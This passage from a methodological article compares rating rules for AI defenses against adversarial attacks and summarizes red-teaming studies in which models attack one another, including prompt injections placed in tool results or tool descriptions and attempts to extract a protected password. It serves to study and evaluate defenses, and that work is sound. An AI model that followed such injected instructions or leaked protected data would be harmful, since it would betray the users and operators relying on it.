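Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging ignores most of the data. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments, it put all the weight on two environments. Online shopping, the only one in which GPT-4 did not come first, received 86.5%. GPT-4 therefore tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a poor way to choose a general assistant, because nobody selects a user's tasks to expose GPT-4's weaknesses.

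Attackers choose their methods to defeat a defense, so concentrating on a few attacks is more reasonable in security. The objection still partly holds if most attackers reuse old methods, because an average weighted by how often each method occurs would then predict actual losses better.

Marris and colleagues argue that it is right to group models together when each is best at something different, because any order within the group would depend on assumptions about which tasks matter. This is a good reason to rate D2 and D3 equally, but it doesn't justify the tie between D1 and D3, because one of that pair is at least as good as the other against every attack. A tester can deal with such cases by publishing the whole table and each defense's worst case alongside the Nash averages.

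A more serious problem is that the results depend on the pool of agents. Lanctot and colleagues ran Nash averaging on eight Atari programs and found a four-way tie, with all the weight on four games. When they added human players and a random program, they found a different four-way tie, with the weight on four games, only one of which had weight before. Part of the change may come from rescaling, since a new agent with the lowest or highest score in a game changes every agent's rescaled score. Attack success rates are already on a common scale, so they avoid that part of the problem.

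Nash averages still depend on which defenses and attacks are in the test. When the developer added D3, A3 became less attractive to the attacker, so the Nash averages of D1 and D2 both improved from 42% to 35%, although neither defense had changed. Nash averages from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same defenses and attacks. Clone invariance prevents a developer from improving a rating by adding copies, but a developer could still improve it by adding a new defense that shifts the attack mixture.

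Users also lose control over which attacks count, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. They can regain some of it by changing the payoffs. Suppose that a successful A1 does 1 unit of damage, a successful A2 does 4, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. With only D1 and D2 in the pool, the attacker always uses A2. The expected damage per attempt is 2.4 for D1 and 0.8 for D2, so D2 is better, whereas the two tied when the payoffs were based on attack success rates alone.

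### Attacks outside the table

A good Nash average doesn't directly measure robustness to untested attacks. For example, Tseng and colleagues' final Go defender would have had an excellent rating against the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker from outside the arms race won most of its games when the defender used a modest amount of search.

Because Nash averaging is clone-invariant, 500 copies of one attack produce the same ratings as a single copy. They also cover no more of what an attacker might try, so it is easy to overestimate how much a large test proves. Balduzzi and colleagues say their method is likely to work best with a diverse set of agents and tasks, but the ratings cannot show whether a set is diverse enough. A tester has to search for new attacks against both the equilibrium mixture of defenses and the defense the developer plans to deploy.

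## Other rating rules for strategic opponents

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, and it gives the same rating to every strategy in the equilibrium mixture, even if their worst cases differ. Researchers have proposed several other rules, each based on its own assumption about how opponents behave, so two rules can rank the same defenses differently.

### Alpha-Rank

A Nash equilibrium describes where players could settle, but players who keep adapting often cycle without settling anywhere. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, therefore rank strategies by how long an evolving population would spend using each one. For agents that play each other, the process goes like this:

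1. Everyone in a population of *m* players uses the same strategy.
2. One player switches to a different strategy, chosen at random.
3. Players copy one another, favoring whichever strategy earns more, until the new strategy has either taken over or died out.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat forever. A strategy's score is the share of time for which the whole population uses it.

Nobody has to simulate this, because a formula gives the chance that a new strategy takes over. If it earns Δ more than the old one, the chance is:

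(1 − e^(−*α*Δ)) / (1 − e^(−*mα*Δ))

If the two strategies earn the same, the chance is 1/*m*. The number *α* sets how strongly players favor the better strategy. In the strong-selection limit, where *α* is very large, a better strategy always takes over and a worse one never does. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising *α* until the ranking stops changing.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The population spends a third of its time on each. With a copy of C added, as in the earlier test of Nash averaging, the population still passes through A, B and C once per cycle. But A lasts only half as long as before, because either C or its copy can now displace it. B and C last as long as before, because only A displaces B and only B displaces C.

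| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| With the copy | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

B now ranks first, although no agent has changed. Unlike Elo, Alpha-Rank can represent a cycle, but copies distort its rankings much as they distort a plain average.

When alpha-Rank is applied to attackers and defenders, it uses a population of each and measures how much time the two populations spend on each combination of a defense and an attack. In the earlier example with two defenses and two attacks, the populations cycle through the four combinations and spend a quarter of their time on each, so D1 and D2 tie. If the tester adds a copy of A1, the share of time spent on D1 rises from 1/2 to 4/7.

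In the strong-selection limit, only the order of the payoffs matters, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of 50. A small change in payoffs can therefore make the scores jump. In the earlier case where A2's success rate against D2 rose from 49% to 51%, alpha-Rank would go from a tie to giving D2 all the weight. A smaller *α* makes the change more gradual, but the scores then depend on the *α* the tester picks.

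Alpha-Rank works for games with many players and for general-sum games, where Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute. The number of strategy combinations still grows quickly with the number of players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 16 algorithms, which can fill the seats of a four-player game in 65,536 ways. Treating the seats as interchangeable reduces this to 3,876.

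### Ratings from a three-player game

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have rated language models with Elo, using prompts that anyone can submit. Elo measures average performance, so the most common kind of prompt has the most influence. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* simulates what happens when developers chase such a rating. Each simulated model has a level of competence at each of several unrelated skills, and each prompt tests a mixture of them. Every round adds a model built to get the highest rating.

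Over 32 simulation runs, optimizing for Elo narrowed the models to a few skills, because they gained points fastest by improving at the skills most prompts tested. The narrowing was worse when each round also added a prompt chosen for how well it separated the existing models. With an equilibrium-based rating, the models kept improving across different skills. The simulated developers optimized only for their rating, so the result shows that Elo encourages narrowing but not how far real models have narrowed.

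The equilibrium comes from a game with three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. A judge then compares the models' answers. The king gains what the rebel loses, except that the rebel gets the lowest possible score for picking the king's model. The prompt player scores more when the judge sees a bigger difference between the answers. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it at equilibrium, so the best possible rating is zero.

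Such a game can have many equilibria, and copies must not affect which one the method chooses. The entropy that Nash averaging uses fails this test, because a strategy with copies gets a larger total share. The replacement, affinity entropy, takes account of how similar the strategies are. Its simplest version is:

*H*(*x*) = 1 − sum over *i* of (sum over *j* of *U*(*i*, *j*) × *x*(*j*))²

*x*(*j*) is the probability of strategy *j*, and *U* is a table of how similar the strategies' payoffs are, with each column scaled to length 1. If A and B are completely dissimilar and B has an exact copy, the formula reduces to 1 − *a*² − (*b*₁ + *b*₂)², where *a* is the probability of A and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the probabilities of the two copies of B. This is highest when *a* is 1/2, no matter how the two copies of B split the other half. The method starts from a mixture with the highest affinity entropy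 and gradually makes play less random until it reaches an equilibrium.

Affinity entropy also fixes a flaw in Nash averaging, which is that adding a copy of an agent can change other agents' ratings. In the earlier example, where A and B were evenly matched and both beat C, adding a copy of B changed C's rating. If the tester picks the equilibrium with the highest affinity entropy, C's rating stays at −1.5.

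The researchers tried their method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added repeats of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo ranking fell sharply with 250 repeats, but it stayed first under the equilibrium rating even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and the researchers warn that it may have favored its own answers, so the ranking can't be taken as an objective assessment of the models. The test of repeated prompts is still informative, because the repeats reuse the same judgments, whether or not those were fair.

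Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used this method in 2026 to rate eight models at Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate the other six players before being found out. A player's chance of winning depends heavily on its role, and the method can split each model's rating by role. Over 31,472 games, its ranking was consistent with those from Elo and another common system, OpenSkill, but its confidence intervals were narrower.

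To rate defenses this way, two players would each pick a defense and the third would pick an attack. The third player scores when the attack works better against one defense than the other, which is a serious drawback for security. An attack that beat every defense 70% of the time would score nothing, so it would not affect the rating.

### Deviation ratings

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be impractical with three or more players. Marris and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be found by linear programming. This equilibrium is a joint probability distribution from which a hypothetical mediator draws one strategy for each player. No player would gain by committing to a single strategy before the draw instead of following the mediator.

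A strategy's deviation gain is what a player would gain by always using it while the others follow the mediator. At an equilibrium, no deviation gain is positive. The ratings come from this procedure:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Record that gain as the rating of the strategies that prevent it from going lower.
3. Keep those ratings fixed and repeat for the remaining strategies, until all of them have a rating.

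Copies make no difference because a copy has the same deviation gain as the original, and repeating a number in a list doesn't change the list's maximum. This argument holds for any number of players and for general-sum games. Marris and colleagues describe their method as the first to achieve clone invariance that broadly.

In the example with A, B and C, A and B have deviation ratings of zero. C gets −2 because the procedure selects the equilibrium that is worst for C, in which everyone plays B. Adding a copy of B does not change these ratings.

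Marris and colleagues present Nash averaging as a special case of their method, apart from a subtracted constant. That is true if a two-player zero-sum game has one equilibrium, but if it has several, the two methods' ratings can differ by more than a constant. In the earlier table of three defenses and three attacks, Nash averaging rates A1, A2 and A3 all at 35%, whereas A3's deviation rating is 2.5 points below those of A1 and A2.

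The method still produces ties. On LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, four models from 2024 tied for first, each strong at something different. Ties matter more for defenses. In the earlier example where a successful A2 does four times as much harm as a successful A1, D1 and D2 both have a deviation rating of zero, but an attacker using A2 would cause an average loss of 2.4 per attempt against D1, three times the highest average loss any attacker could cause against D2.

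Marris and colleagues also tested whether their ratings help developers choose which strategies to keep. They started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the strategies closer to an equilibrium of the full game, but in a general-sum game only deviation ratings did. They tested only one game of each kind.

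### Ranking by regret

A simpler approach is to pick one equilibrium and rank strategies by their regret (the payoff they give up) when everyone else follows it. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) does this for a tournament in which six programs run competing computer manufacturers. Programs in the equilibrium mixture have no regret, so they tie for first.

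The three researchers ranked 11 programs from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments against an equilibrium of the 2006 programs:

| Program | Regret (millions of dollars) | Average profit in its own final |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex 2006 | 0 | 5.85 |
| PhantAgent 2006 | 0 | 4.15 |
| Deep Maize 2006, semifinal version | 0 | did not play |
| Mertacor 2005 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deep Maize 2006, final version | 0.95 | 3.58 |
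| TacTex 2005 | 5.96 | 4.74 |

TacTex had the highest profit in the 2005 final but came last of the 11 programs when Jordan and colleagues measured them all against the same strong opposition. The rankings can differ because a tournament score depends on which opponents entered. The same measurements also suggest that the Deep Maize team weakened its program between the semifinal and the final.

Other factors may explain part of TacTex's fall. In the tournament it learned from one game to the next, but the version in the simulations could not. The simulations also used the 2006 rules, which differed slightly from the ones the 2005 programs were built for.

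The method works for general-sum games with many players, but the ranking depends on the chosen equilibrium. Jordan and colleagues found only one symmetric equilibrium among the 2006 programs and could not rule out others. When a game has several equilibria, they suggest averaging each program's results across them. In a zero-sum attack table, a defense's regret is its Nash average minus the value of the game, so ranking by regret produces the same ties as Nash averaging.

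### Voting and copied tasks

Voting methods need only each task's ranking of the agents, so a tester can combine tasks scored on different scales. Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting rules on eight programs that play Atari games. All nine rules ranked Rainbow first, and only one program changed places relative to the others.

They also tested how well each rule predicted results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. They fitted each rule to most of the games and predicted the order in which players finished in the rest. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many rivals they beat head to head, made fewer errors than Elo. So did approval voting, in which the top two or three players in each game get a point. The Borda count, which gives points for every place, made more errors than Elo.

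Voting discards the size of each difference between defenses, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge. If one attack succeeds 1% of the time against D1 and 2% against D2, and another succeeds 90% against D1 and 10% against D2, each defense gets one vote.

They also reject one part of clone invariance. They want copies of an agent to have no effect, but consider it too constraining to require the same for copies of a task. Repetition lets testers give important tasks more weight, and it can also carry information. If 80 of the last 100 attacks on an agent used A1, a developer would want to know that, and a rule that treated the 80 as one attack would hide it.

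*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that ignoring copied agents is not enough when the public supplies the prompts. Someone can submit the same prompt hundreds of times to help a favorite model, and that repetition is not evidence of what most users need.

The reply is even stronger for attack benchmarks, where the number of versions of an attack may reflect only how easy it was to reword. Even accurate counts go out of date when attackers adapt. Lanctot and colleagues' argument is right for attackers who don't adapt, and a tester who knows how common each attack is can still publish a weighted average as a separate figure.

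### Choosing a rule

Two comparisons from 2026 support voting methods and even Elo for ordinary benchmarks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods find the correct ranking when every test costs money. Elo was consistently reliable despite its known faults. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to reduce disagreement with the individual results, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on Atari. In the artificial data, each task's ranking was a noisy version of one true ranking. The comparison therefore shows which method finds such a ranking fastest, but defenses facing adaptive attackers may have no single true ranking.

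*Nash without Numbers* (2026) combines voting with game theory. It gives each Atari program one of four grades per game, then finds the equilibrium against an opponent who chooses the games. The program Rainbow ranks first, whereas Nash averaging on the raw scores had produced a four-way tie. If defenses against attacks were graded relative to one another, a defense could get the top grade against an attack that usually beats it, as long as the other defenses did worse.

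A tester can also use different rating rules for different parts of an evaluation. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses alpha-Rank within each game, where cycles can occur, and Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine results across games.

The choice of rating rule can change which defense looks best. In the example with three defenses and three attacks, Nash averaging, deviation ratings and regret all rate the defenses equally. In the strong-selection limit with a large population, alpha-Rank puts D3 first, with 47% of the time compared with 37% for D2 and 16% for D1. A maximal lottery also chooses D3. But D2 has the best (lowest) worst case, at 50% compared with 60% for the other two.

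The rules disagree because they answer different questions about a defense:

- **Alpha-Rank:** How long would it stay in use if both sides kept switching to whatever currently works better?
- **Three-player ratings:** How well does it compare with strong rival defenses on the attacks that best separate them?
- **Deviation ratings and regret:** How much would the defender lose by always using it while everyone else kept to an equilibrium?
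- **Voting:** How consistently do the attacks in the test rank it above other defenses?

A tester needs the worst-case success rate or exploitability to evaluate a developer's single deployed defense against an attacker who studies it, because none of the questions above covers that case.

The table compares the rules on four properties and includes Elo and Nash averaging for reference. "Smoothly" means that a small change in the results never causes a large change in the ratings.

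| Rule | Handles cycles | Ignores copies | Changes smoothly with data | Works beyond two-player zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | No | No | Yes | Not in its standard form |
| Nash averaging | Yes | Yes, if there is one equilibrium | No | No |
| Alpha-Rank | Yes | No | Only if *α* is moderate | Yes |
| Three-player ratings | Yes | Yes, for exact copies | No | Yes |
| Deviation ratings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
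| Ranking by regret | Yes | Yes, if the chosen equilibrium stays the same | No | Yes |
| Voting | Maximal lotteries do | Copied agents under some rules, but not copied tasks | No | Yes |

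## How noise, attack budget and the choice of attackers change a ranking

Every rating rule uses a table of results, and a slightly different test would have produced a different table. A ranking of defenders is stable if the order stays the same under new random seeds, a larger attack budget, added attackers and different scenario weights.

Much of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model attacked itself and the other two in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets. The study ran each combination of scenario, attacker and defender five times, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not.

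The other study, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), audited the simulated network that Masukawa and colleagues used to test Trident.

### New random seeds

A random seed determines a program's random choices. CAGE 4's evaluation script fixes the seed for the network but not for the defender, so the same defender can score differently on each run. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP, one of the benchmark's two reference defenders, on the same 100 episodes with four seeds. The 95% confidence interval for its average score was −203 to −180. Two of the runs differed by 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separate first place from second on the official leaderboard.

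The average of one 100-episode run has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leaders' scores are as noisy as KEEP's, a tester would need about 2,900 episodes per leader to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 4.65 points. The other reference defender, H-MARL Expert, beat KEEP by 51 points, which is far too much to be sampling noise.

Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and used it to train three defenders from scratch, each with a different seed. They scored −317, −219 and −190. A ranking of trained defenders is therefore weak evidence about which training method is best.

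For attack success rates, a standard formula gives the number of trials needed to tell two defenders apart:

trials per defender = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 8% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 trials per defender.

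Jain and colleagues had 315 contests per defender, enough to tell 8% from about 15%. Attackers beat Opus 7.9% of the time, GPT-5.4 9.5% and Gemini 16.8%. If Opus and GPT-5.4 were equally robust, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear more than half the time. (The conference abstract of the study gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

### A larger attack budget

Jain and colleagues also scored the same contests as if they had ended earlier:

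| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found almost nothing. Gemini was the weakest defender at every cutoff, but Opus and GPT-5.4 changed places between rounds 10 and 15, which could easily be chance. All three rates were still rising at the end, so the order after 50 rounds is unknown.

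Success curves can cross even without noise. Suppose each try against defender X has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, independently of earlier tries. Defender Y always fails in 5% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. With one try per scenario, attackers beat X 1% of the time and Y 5% of the time. By the sixth try X does worse than Y, and after 100 tries attackers have succeeded in 63% of scenarios against X but only 5% against Y.

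*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes measuring how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a stated share of targets, which would reveal this difference. The method predicts that number by fitting a curve to results from a small test, which saves money but makes the prediction depend on the curve's shape.

A small budget can also exaggerate the benefit of a defense. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a document-search model with a version trained to resist manipulated text. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when attackers searched only briefly for an attack than when they searched longer.

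The ranking of two defenders could also depend on whether the attack budget is measured in queries or compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out that attacks using the same number of queries can differ in compute by orders of magnitude. An attack that looks efficient per query may therefore be inefficient per unit of compute.

More rounds help attackers partly because they learn from earlier ones. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts, with or without a record of earlier attempts. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

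When the defender also remembered the conversation, attackers won 31% of contests instead of 57%. Rewriting the attackers' instructions for a defender with memory didn't help them, and they won only 15%. Memory did not change the defenders' ranking. Out of 18 contests in each condition, GPT-5.4 lost 8 without memory and 3 with it, Opus lost 9 and 6, and Gemini lost 14 and 8.

### Added attackers

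A new attacker can greatly lower every defender's score without changing their ranking. Rice and colleagues wrote a more damaging attacker for CAGE 4 by hand, with no training or search. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. Both defenders' losses grew about sixfold, and H-MARL Expert stayed ahead.

In Jain and colleagues' study, too, no two of the three attackers ranked a pair of defenders in opposite orders over the full set of scenarios, although some pairs tied.

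Moving an attack to a different place can change a ranking far more. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical injected text either in the data that a tool returned or in the tool's description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 9% of the time through the data and 75% through the description, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 55% and 7%.

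Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order, close to the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Some of these reversals may be between models with nearly equal rates. Ranking each model by the worse of its two rates changed the order of only 15 pairs compared with a test of tool data alone.

However, the pattern was fairly predictable. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four task suites to predict which route would be more dangerous for each model in the fourth, and they were right 77% of the time.

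#### Pooling attackers

For each defender, Jain and colleagues compared the most successful single attacker with all three attackers together. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs, but they also had three times as many contests.

The counts of distinct inputs don't show that using a variety of attackers helped. Every successful contest produced a different input, so the number of distinct inputs equaled the number of wins. If the best attacker had run three times as long and kept winning at the same rate without repeating an input, it would have found more inputs than the pool did. Against Opus, for example, it would have found about 45, compared with the pool's 25.

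A better reason to pool attackers is to find different kinds of weakness. Counting the scenarios in which attackers won at least once gives a more modest result:

| Defender | Claude Opus 4.6 attacking alone | All three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7 scenarios | 7 scenarios |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 12 |

The extra attackers exposed three more weaknesses in Gemini but no new ones in Opus. Even this comparison is uncertain because the Opus attacker had only five contests per scenario against each defender. It never won in a scenario about a game merchant, but in a later experiment it beat Gemini in 10 of 15 contests in the same scenario.

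#### Replaying old attacks

Testers can save money by collecting successful attacks and replaying them against other defenders. Jain and colleagues did this with 62 successful attack sequences, replaying each one three times against each defender. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the defender they were developed on and 12% against the others. They failed a third of the time on their original target partly because the collection includes attacks that first succeeded by luck.

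The results also depended heavily on where the attacks came from:

| Attacks developed against | Success against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Opus looks like the weakest defender if the collected attacks were developed against Opus, and the strongest if they were developed against either of the other two defenders. A shared library of old attacks therefore makes whichever defender its creators studied most look weaker than it should.

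#### When no attack succeeds

Suppose an attacker fails in all 300 independent trials. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Kaur (2026) gets nearly the same number from the reverse calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A tester needs 299 trials without a failure to keep the chance of passing an agent with a 1% failure rate below 5%.

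The limit applies only to the attacker that produced the trials. In an experiment at Microsoft, for example, Huang, Payne and colleagues had AI agents haggle over coffee beans and counted how often the seller accepted less than the beans were worth to it (*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*). When GPT-5 played both sides with no special instructions, neither side made a losing deal in 1,000 rounds. The same formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of losing deals.

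They then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to bargaining, to generate about 30,000 unusual strategies for the buyer. GPT-5 lost money as the seller in 0.5% of rounds against these strategies. The 0.3% limit was reasonable for the ordinary buyer but too low for a buyer using them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost money in 0.2% of rounds and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%, so Qwen3-4B is clearly the weakest of the three. The order of the other two, at 0.2% and 0.5%, is less certain because telling those rates apart takes about 6,100 independent rounds per seller, and rounds with similar strategies are not fully independent.

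A less successful attacker is sometimes better for comparing defenders. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack beats risky models 90% of the time and safer models 10% of the time, so any one attempt is nine times as likely to fail against a safer model. An attack that beats both kinds 90% of the time doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

### Changed scenario weights

Jain and colleagues gave all 21 scenarios equal weight, but their overall success rates hide opposite weaknesses. In one scenario, a coding assistant has to protect another user's password. In another, an agent that decides which conference papers to accept has to ignore fabricated review scores. After noticing large differences in these scenarios, the researchers ran 60 new contests per defender in each:

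| Scenario | Opus 4.6 lost | GPT-5.4 lost | Gemini 2.5 Pro lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a password | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Ignoring fabricated scores | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus and Gemini change places between the two scenarios, and the differences are much too large to be noise.

The overall ranking therefore depends on how much each scenario counts. With equal weights, the password scenario makes up just under 5% of the total. In the original 945 contests, Opus would fall behind GPT-5.4 if that share were above 7.5%, and behind Gemini if it were above 18%. Removing the support-ticket scenario would leave Opus and GPT-5.4 tied, with 17 losses each in 300 contests.

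Changing the definition of a successful attack can also change the ranking. Under the main scoring rule, a violation counted only if it appeared in particular parts of the defender's output. A broader rule that counted protected text anywhere raised the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. It also put GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus, with attack success rates of 10.8% and 15.2% respectively. Most of the added cases came from two scenarios, and in some the defender was repeating text that the attacker had supplied.

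CAGE 4's simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine restored, even if the simulator ignores the order because the defender is busy. The benchmark's published reward tables don't list this penalty, which accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Restoring machines may well deserve a penalty, but a reader of the leaderboard would not know that most of the gap comes from how often each defender orders a restore.

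A small change to the safeguards can also nearly close the gap between two models. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling defenders to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Over six scenarios, Gemini's losses fell from 64% to 30% and GPT-5.4's from 31% to 27%. GPT-5.4 stayed ahead, but the gap shrank from 33 points to 3. The paragraph did not change the total number of password leaks, so Gemini would benefit less if the password scenario carried more weight.

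### Intervals for ranks

A tester can report a range of plausible ranks for each defender, much as one reports a margin of error for a score. The usual method is bootstrapping, which Wellman and colleagues used for regret. For ranks, it works like this:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the test, allowing repeats. Keep each scenario's results for all the defenders together.
2. Rank the defenders on the scenarios drawn.
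3. Repeat thousands of times and count how often each defender takes each rank.
4. For each defender, report the range that covers, say, the middle 80% of its ranks.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied a version of this to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first place, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples and had an 80% interval from rank 1 to rank 6. Thirteen models had overlapping intervals that put them in the same top tier.

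The ordinary bootstrap overstates the certainty of a ranking when models are nearly tied. If one of two equally good models happens to be slightly ahead, new samples tend to preserve that accidental lead because they all come from the same data. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, in this case 268. Smaller samples vary more, which makes the accidental lead matter less.

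The top-ranked model has usually had some luck, so its score is also likely to be too good. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified is about 0.9 points too high. In a security test, the measured attack success rate against the top defender would tend to be too low for the same reason.

The width of an interval depends on what the tester treats as the random sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on questions from 57 subjects, asking each question in 100 different ways. Each model had a single possible rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but many intervals overlapped when they treated the subjects as the sample.

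The choice of what to count as one observation also changes the result for Opus and Gemini. If each of Jain and colleagues' contests counts as one, the gap between the two defenders is 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14. If each of the 21 scenarios counts as one, the interval is about −2 to 20, so even Gemini's position below Opus is uncertain. The narrower interval is right for a claim about these 21 scenarios, and the wider one for a claim about new scenarios of the same kind.

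### Ranking from an incomplete table

Some pairings of an attack and a defender need more runs than others. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) shows how to allocate runs for an alpha-Rank rating. In the strong-selection limit, alpha-Rank uses only the order of the payoffs, so a tester can stop measuring a pair once the order is clear.

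The method keeps a confidence interval for each payoff. It repeatedly picks a comparison whose two intervals still overlap and runs more games for it. When the intervals separate, it drops the comparison.

Rowland and colleagues also give a formula for the number of runs needed in the simpler approach, which runs every pairing equally often. For attack success rates, it matches the formula for limiting payoff errors in an empirical game if the permitted error is half the smallest difference that affects the ranking and each player's payoffs are counted separately. In the earlier example with two defenses and two attacks, the smallest difference is 30 points, between A1 and A2 against D2, so the formula requires about 130 runs per pairing for 95% confidence. If the smallest difference were 2 points, it would require about 29,000.

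The method has trouble with close comparisons. If two payoffs are exactly equal, their intervals may never separate, and no adaptive method is guaranteed to stop. In a test with ten soccer-playing programs, the stricter versions of the method used all 100,000 available games. Some of these versions used most of their games on a few close pairs and left many easier comparisons unresolved, so demanding more certainty about each pair led to more mistakes overall.

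When the budget runs out, a tester can still calculate the highest and lowest alpha-Rank score each strategy could have, given the remaining uncertainty. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) uses a different way to choose games, running whichever one should reveal the most about the final ranking. Two closely matched strategies then play fewer games if the result between them hardly affects the ranking.

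Carrying the uncertainty through to the ratings is especially important for rules like Nash averaging, whose ratings can jump when one payoff changes slightly.

### When to report a tie

A tester can use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of defenders and leaves others unranked. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts a pair as unresolved if the confidence interval for their difference, adjusted for the number of pairs compared, includes zero.

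Opus and GPT-5.4 would share first place on Jain and colleagues' 21 scenarios if each scenario had equal weight, and Gemini would come third. All three would tie on new scenarios of the same kind.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest setting a margin below which a difference is too small to matter. With a margin of 2 points, for example, a tester would rank one defender above another only if the evidence showed a gap of more than 2 points. This prevents a very large test from strictly ranking defenders on trivial differences, and it gives a tester a reason to stop measuring two defenders that are almost equal.

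More data would not break some ties. Opus is worse than Gemini at protecting passwords but better at ignoring fabricated scores, and running more contests would only make both differences more certain. A tester who ranks one defender above another only when it does at least as well in every scenario would leave this pair unranked. A developer could still choose between them, because Opus's weakness matters little in an agent that never handles passwords.

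## What a robustness claim should state

Even a ranking with careful uncertainty intervals describes only one test. A developer who calls an agent robust is also making a claim about future attacks, and the evidence needed depends on the specific claim.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What would refute it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named set:** attacks in a named set succeed at most *x*% of the time | Runs of the whole set against a named version of the agent, with a judge that someone has checked | A rerun with a clearly higher rate, or a faulty judge | When the agent changes |
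| **Budget:** no attacker with a stated budget succeeds more than *x*% of the time | Failure by several strong attackers who adapted to this agent | One attacker who does better within the budget | When the agent changes or attackers improve |
| **Pool:** neither side can gain more than *x* points by switching to another strategy in a named pool | A payoff table with limits on its errors | A strategy already in the pool that gains more | When either side finds a new strategy |
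| **Proof:** under stated assumptions, no attack can exceed a stated limit | A checked proof, and evidence that the deployed agent meets the assumptions | A mistake in the proof, or an assumption that the deployed agent violates | When a change to the agent or its surroundings breaks an assumption |

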